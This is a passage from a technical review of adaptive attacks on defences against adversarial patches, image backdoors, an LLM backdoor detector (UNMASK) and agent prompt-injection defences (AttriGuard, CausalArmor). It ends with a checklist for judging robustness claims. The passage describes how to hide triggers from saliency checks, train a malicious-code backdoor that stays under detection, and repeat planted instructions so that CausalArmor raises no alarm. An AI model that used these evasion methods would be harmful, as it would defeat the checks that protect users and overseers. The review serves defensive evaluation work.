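Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the check. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can keep changing the attack until it passes. A check that catches 99% of ordinary stickers may catch far fewer adaptive ones, so the defender has to test it against those separately.

### Measuring evasion and attack success together

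Evading a check usually costs the attacker something. A fainter sticker is harder to locate but also less likely to change the label. Counting evasion alone is misleading, because a blank sheet of paper passes every check. The useful figure is the share of attacked inputs that do both:

$$\Pr(\text{works and passes})=\Pr(\text{works})\times\Pr(\text{passes}\mid\text{works})$$

In SentiNet's ordinary ImageNet test, the patch fooled the network on 338 of 400 pictures, and SentiNet missed five of those. The patch therefore fooled the network undetected on 5 of 400 pictures, or about 1.3%. If a weaker, adaptive patch fooled the network only half the time but SentiNet missed 40% of those successes, the patch would fool the network undetected on 20% of pictures, about 16 times as often.

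The second factor, the rate of passing the check, has to be measured only on attacks that fool the model. If a patch fools the model on half the pictures and passes the check on half, it could do both on anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. The figure would be 0% if the patch passed only on pictures where it didn't fool the model, which is plausible for a check that looks for influence on the prediction.

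The joint rate also applies to a single attempt. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, although the failures might alert the defender.

A defender should first attack each stage of the check separately to find the weak ones, then attack the whole pipeline, because a patch built to evade one stage may fail against another or happen to evade it too.

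### Hiding a patch's influence

A check that uses a saliency map assumes that whatever controls the prediction shows up on the map. Chou and colleagues tested this by optimising patches both to fool an ImageNet classifier and to stay out of SentiNet's heatmap. They varied the relative weight of these two goals and, for each weighting, put each of 40 patches on 100 pictures. They counted a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped with the heatmap.

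The better the patches were hidden from the heatmap, the less often they fooled the classifier. At the best compromise, they did both in about 10% of the pictures. SentiNet's evasion rate could be lower than this, because SentiNet might still have recognised an attack from the part of the patch that the heatmap covered. It could also be higher, since a better search could find better patches.

Chou and colleagues also tried to move the heatmap away from the patch. They could produce almost any heatmap by changing every pixel, but when they could change only a small region, the heatmap stayed close to that region. They illustrate this with individual pictures and give no success rate.

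They did not attack the complete system, and for some other stages they offer arguments instead of tests. An attacker might build a patch in which one part resembles a second label, so that SentiNet subtracts that part from its mask. They expect this to be very difficult and leave it for others to try. After inspecting the segmentation algorithm, they also judged a small patch unlikely to disrupt it across the rest of the picture.

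Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu against patches covering 7% of the picture, trained to produce a chosen label while keeping the saliency inside the patch low. Jujutsu reduced average attack success over four datasets from 99% to 4.9%. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, since a patch has to influence the prediction to change it.

The conflict is probably real, but some of the fall to 4.9% may reflect the attacker's limited computing power. Chen and colleagues had to recompute the saliency map throughout training, so they used only 200 training pictures and averaged 5 noisy maps instead of 50. Even so, training one patch for the Places365 dataset took about 18 days. They estimate that their earlier settings would have taken about 540 days.

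A second test used 2,000 pictures and patches trained to survive Jujutsu's repair stage. When Jujutsu erased half of the suspect pixels, an average of 48% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 28% to about 60% across datasets. Erasing all the suspect pixels reduced the average to 22%. Patches trained to survive the loss of 75% of their pixels almost never worked.

The remaining 22% probably got past the transplant test, since a full repair should remove any patch that Jujutsu has located. On ImageNet, the patches trained to work even after losing half their pixels fooled the undefended classifier 76.8% of the time instead of 99%, and Jujutsu missed 23.5% of the attacks. Weaker attacks were harder for the transplant test to detect, as with the smallest patches in the main test.

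Patches aimed at the repair stage succeeded 22% of the time against the strictest setting, compared with 4.9% for patches aimed at detection. A defender who tested each stage only against the attack aimed at it would have missed this difference.

### Patches that are too large

SentiNet's noise control, which rules out regions that change labels simply by covering things up, also helps large attacks evade detection. Chou and colleagues enlarged the toaster patch and made it partly transparent. Once the patch filled more than about 35% of the picture, SentiNet could classify it as harmless even though the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

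They point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster would produce the same label, so it is unclear whether such a patch is an attack. That is a fair question about definitions, but it doesn't help a defender whose system acts on the wrong label. A person would easily notice a patch this large, so the gap matters most where nobody looks at the pictures.

Other systems also have size limits. Jujutsu detected 99% of patches covering 8% to 10% of the picture, but part of a much larger patch would remain outside its box. A trigger larger than TRIM's 25% limit on segment size would escape unless the segmentation network divided it into smaller pieces.

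### Attacks made for a single input

The transplant test can miss a patch an attacker optimises for one photograph. Chou and colleagues name such patches as an open problem and do not measure how well SentiNet handles them. Chen and colleagues exclude them by assuming the attacker does not know the exact input. That assumption is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign, which cameras film from many positions, but much less so for a picture the attacker uploads, because the attacker then knows every pixel.

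Jujutsu also works only if the attacker's patch forces the same label when transplanted onto other pictures. An attacker who would accept any wrong label does not need such a patch. Chen and colleagues tried to handle these attacks by skipping the transplant and repairing every picture, but reported very limited success.

Backdoor attackers can also avoid reusing one trigger by using the "input-aware" triggers that Abbasi and colleagues describe, which differ from picture to picture. TRIM does not use a transplant test, but these triggers were still the hardest for it to counter among those Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried. On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced their attack success from 98.12% to 16.34%, compared with a final rate of 3.30% for a fixed square. Three other defences left attack success between 21.6% and 47.3%.

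Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that triggers specific to one picture rarely match those stored in TRIM's cache and are harder to isolate. The second reason may matter more, because VSSC, another attack with triggers specific to each picture, succeeded only 5.13% of the time after TRIM repaired the pictures. Its triggers are visible objects, which a segmentation network can probably outline more easily. But that test used ImageNet-10, so the dataset could also explain the difference.

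### Several triggers in one input

Two equally strong triggers can evade a defense that covers one region at a time, because the uncovered trigger can still control the prediction. But when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put two separate triggers in each CIFAR-10 picture, TRIM reduced attack success from 91.56% to 3.45%, almost as low as with one trigger.

The two triggers may have had different target labels, which would make the attack easier to detect. In the paper's road-sign example, one trigger makes the model classify a 30 km/h sign as "50" and the other makes it classify the sign as "80". Covering the stronger trigger would change the label even if the weaker one then determined the prediction, so TRIM would detect the stronger one. If the CIFAR-10 test used the same design, it did not include the hardest case, which is two equally strong triggers with the same target label.

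Masking regions in pairs would handle that case, but the defender would need 1,326 more masked copies for a picture with 52 segments, one for each pair.

A trigger whose pieces work only together is easier to stop, since the defender doesn't have to find every piece. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested one with several separate parts, and the attack's success rate fell from 88.21% to 2.03%.

### Patterns with no region to cover

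Blended and warped triggers affect the whole picture, so a defender cannot cover them and leave the rest intact.

TRIM's results seem to contradict this for blended triggers. On six datasets, repair cut the Blended attack's success rate from at least 92% to between 3.4% and 10.1%. But the triggers in the main test may have been small patches, so these results are weak evidence about patterns that fill the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test warped triggers.

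Abbasi and colleagues conclude that triggers specific to one input and triggers that survive image transformations can evade checks made while a model is in use. They also describe attacks that need both a backdoor and a disturbance calculated for a particular input. These attacks can bypass defences that look for only one of the two.

### When the attacker has also trained the model

Unlike a patch attacker, a backdoor attacker can change the network as well as the trigger, including the gradients that a defender uses to calculate a saliency map. Chou and colleagues' heatmap tests used an untampered network, so the 10% figure does not apply to a network trained to keep its trigger off the map. The attacker might also train the network to classify SentiNet's noise pattern as the target label, but the defender can reduce this risk by choosing the pattern after training.

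Masking is harder for a backdoor attacker to evade than a saliency map, because the defender calculates the map while the trigger is still visible. A mask that hides the whole trigger makes the attacked and clean copies of a picture identical, however the attacker trained the model. The attacker could train the model to return the target label for every masked picture, but the defender would notice this when masking clean pictures.

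Wang and colleagues directly tested whether an attacker could evade UNMASK, which looks for words in a prompt that strongly influence a model's first predictions and do not fit their context. Their attacker trained a backdoor into LLaDA-8B to make it write malicious code, while penalising the change that the trigger caused in those first predictions. The backdoor worked 82% of the time without the penalty and 6% of the time with the weakest penalty with a reported success rate. Stronger penalties reduced this to 2%.

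For this backdoor, the attacker apparently could not remove the trigger's influence without removing the attack. But the test covered only one model and one task. At a penalty weight of 0.3, the trigger's median influence had fallen from 4.44 to 0.11, but Wang and colleagues report no attack success rate for weights below 0.5. This gap matters because an attacker would be most interested in the weakest penalty that hides the trigger. Wang and colleagues also give no detection rates for the penalised models.

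Another of their results suggests the conflict may be weaker for other tasks. The backdoor that inserted the attacker's content worked 96% of the time even though its trigger had little influence. UNMASK caught it mainly because the trigger did not fit the prompt. The penalty targeted only influence, and Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who also trained the model to make the trigger seem to fit. Such an attacker would also have some control over the score for fit, because UNMASK calculates it with the tampered model.

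In a test with common words as triggers, the backdoor used "please", "given" or "function" at the start of a coding prompt, and UNMASK detected all the attacked prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. "Given" and "function" appeared in 23% and 15% of clean coding instructions, so UNMASK does not depend on the trigger being rare. But a common word in an odd place may still fit its context badly.

Trigger phrases are a harder test because UNMASK masks one token at a time. The remaining words may keep the backdoor active and make the masked word easier to predict, which would lower both scores. Wang and colleagues trained twelve backdoors triggered by phrases, and each worked at least 93% of the time. The table shows the detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%.

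| Trigger phrase | Malicious code | Harmful requests | Changed attribute | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo ocean" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "ember glacier" | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| "beautiful butterfly gone" | 100% | 93% | 98% | 61% |

The longest phrase caused the most misses. Detection was worst for inserted content, where even a single-word trigger had little influence. Three phrases are too few to show how detection changes with phrase length. A defender worried about longer triggers could mask neighbouring words together.

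### An independent benchmark of object detectors

The people who built the defences ran the tests above. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences that other researchers had published. It used 94 patches on pictures of people and measured average precision (AP), a score from 0% to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more people and adds fewer false boxes. Without a defence, patches meant to hide people lowered the average AP to 30.7%.

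Two of the defences, SAC and PAD, find the patch with a segmentation network and remove it before the detector runs. Against patches designed without accounting for the defence, SAC raised the average AP to 60.9% and PAD to 76.1%. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches with full knowledge of each defence, the patches could easily bypass SAC but had little effect on PAD.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to the Segment Anything Model, the large segmentation network that TRIM also uses. PAD uses it to look for regions whose content does not belong with the surroundings. Attackers normally improve a patch by following gradients through the defence. Zheng and colleagues say this is difficult with PAD because the network is large and PAD relies on meaning.

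This explanation suggests only that a patch that evades the check is hard to find, which is weaker evidence than a conflict between evading the check and fooling the model. If gradients through PAD are hard to use, an attacker might still train patches against a simpler substitute or look for weaknesses by trial and error. By contrast, Chou and colleagues left neural segmentation out of SentiNet, although it would have been faster, because earlier work had shown that an attacker could control the size and position of the segments.

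Some of PAD's robustness may still be real. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of patch that look like natural images, and PAD raised AP by 9.7 and 13.4 points, while SAC raised it by at most 0.2 points. PAD therefore does not need a patch to look like noise. However, it tends to remove too much, often marking large areas of background as part of the patch. In tests with printed patches, it also marked people as patches and performed worse than many of the other defences. A defence that removes a lot is harder to evade, but it also damages clean content. Until someone tries other kinds of search, PAD's result shows only that one type of attack failed.

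Zheng and colleagues explain more convincingly why two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, are relatively robust. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, unpredictable detail. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch that suppresses these properties also becomes less effective. But both defences were weak to begin with. Against ordinary patches, Zmask averaged 56.7% AP and Jedi 58.9%. A defence that loses little under an adaptive attack may still protect less well than one that starts higher and loses more.

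The natural-looking patches also show why evasion and harm belong in the same table.

| Patch | AP without defence | AP with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, conventional | 36.6% | 48.8% |
| AdvPatch, conventional | 33.9% | 52.4% |
| GNAP, natural-looking | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| DM-NAP, natural-looking | 71.2% | 71.4% |

The detector was much better at finding people with the natural-looking patches in place than with conventional patches that SAC had partly removed, even though SAC did almost nothing against the natural-looking ones. Counting missed patches would therefore wrongly rank the natural-looking patches as the most dangerous.

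Some attackers can evade a trained defence without knowing anything about it. With SAC in place, AP was only 4.2% against AdvCloak, a type of patch SAC had not been trained on. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, still without AdvCloak, AP rose to 71.3%. Defenders should therefore test against unfamiliar attacks as well as adaptive ones.

### Adaptive attacks on agents

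AttriGuard reruns an agent on a version of the outside text with the instructions weakened. He et al. tested it against an attacker who knows the defence and the user's task, sees the agent's inputs and outputs, and can use the defence's responses to improve the planted text over many attempts. These attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent based on Gemini 2.5, although none of the standard attacks had. Other defences that had done well in the standard tests let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of the stronger attacks.

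This test is harsher than most real attacks in one way, since real attackers rarely see a user's private session. But it used an automated search adapted from earlier work, and a person might find planted text that the search would miss. He et al. state that AttriGuard is not provably robust, because the agent still reads the outside text while it plans.

CausalArmor, from Kim and colleagues, removes tool results one at a time, so repeated instructions could hide each other's effect, just as two triggers can. In the earlier example, the newsletter with the planted instruction scored 2.00 per token and the user's request scored 0.05. If a second tool result contained the same instruction, removing only the newsletter might lower the log-probability of the harmful email from −3.0 to −3.3. That is a score of 0.03 per token, so CausalArmor would raise no alarm at its default threshold.

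Removing both tool results together would restore the score of 2.00. A defender can therefore test for this weakness by repeating planted instructions in several places and scoring groups of tool results as well as single ones. A higher $\tau$ would also catch this case, but would cause more unnecessary cleaning.

### How to read a robustness claim

A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that a masking check resists evasion.

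1. Did anyone run an adaptive test? Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report none for TRIM, so its low attack success rates describe attackers who did not know about it.
2. How much did the attacker know, and how hard did they try? An adaptive attack should have at least as many training examples and attempts as the ordinary attack it replaces.
3. Did the attack face the complete system? Results for a single stage help to find weaknesses but do not give an evasion rate.
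4. Does the evaluation report how often attacks both worked and passed? For a system that repairs inputs, the final output should decide whether an attack worked.
5. Which attacks does the threat model exclude? Common exclusions are large patches, attacks made for one input, several triggers at once and patterns without a clear region.
6. Could the attacker have trained the model? If so, the test should include models trained with the check in mind.
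7. Why did the attack fail? A demonstrated conflict between hiding and attacking is better evidence than a search that made no progress.
8. What happened to clean inputs at the same settings? Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting false positives, added delay and any loss of ordinary performance alongside the detection rate.
9. How many models and tasks did the test cover, and has anyone outside the original team repeated it?
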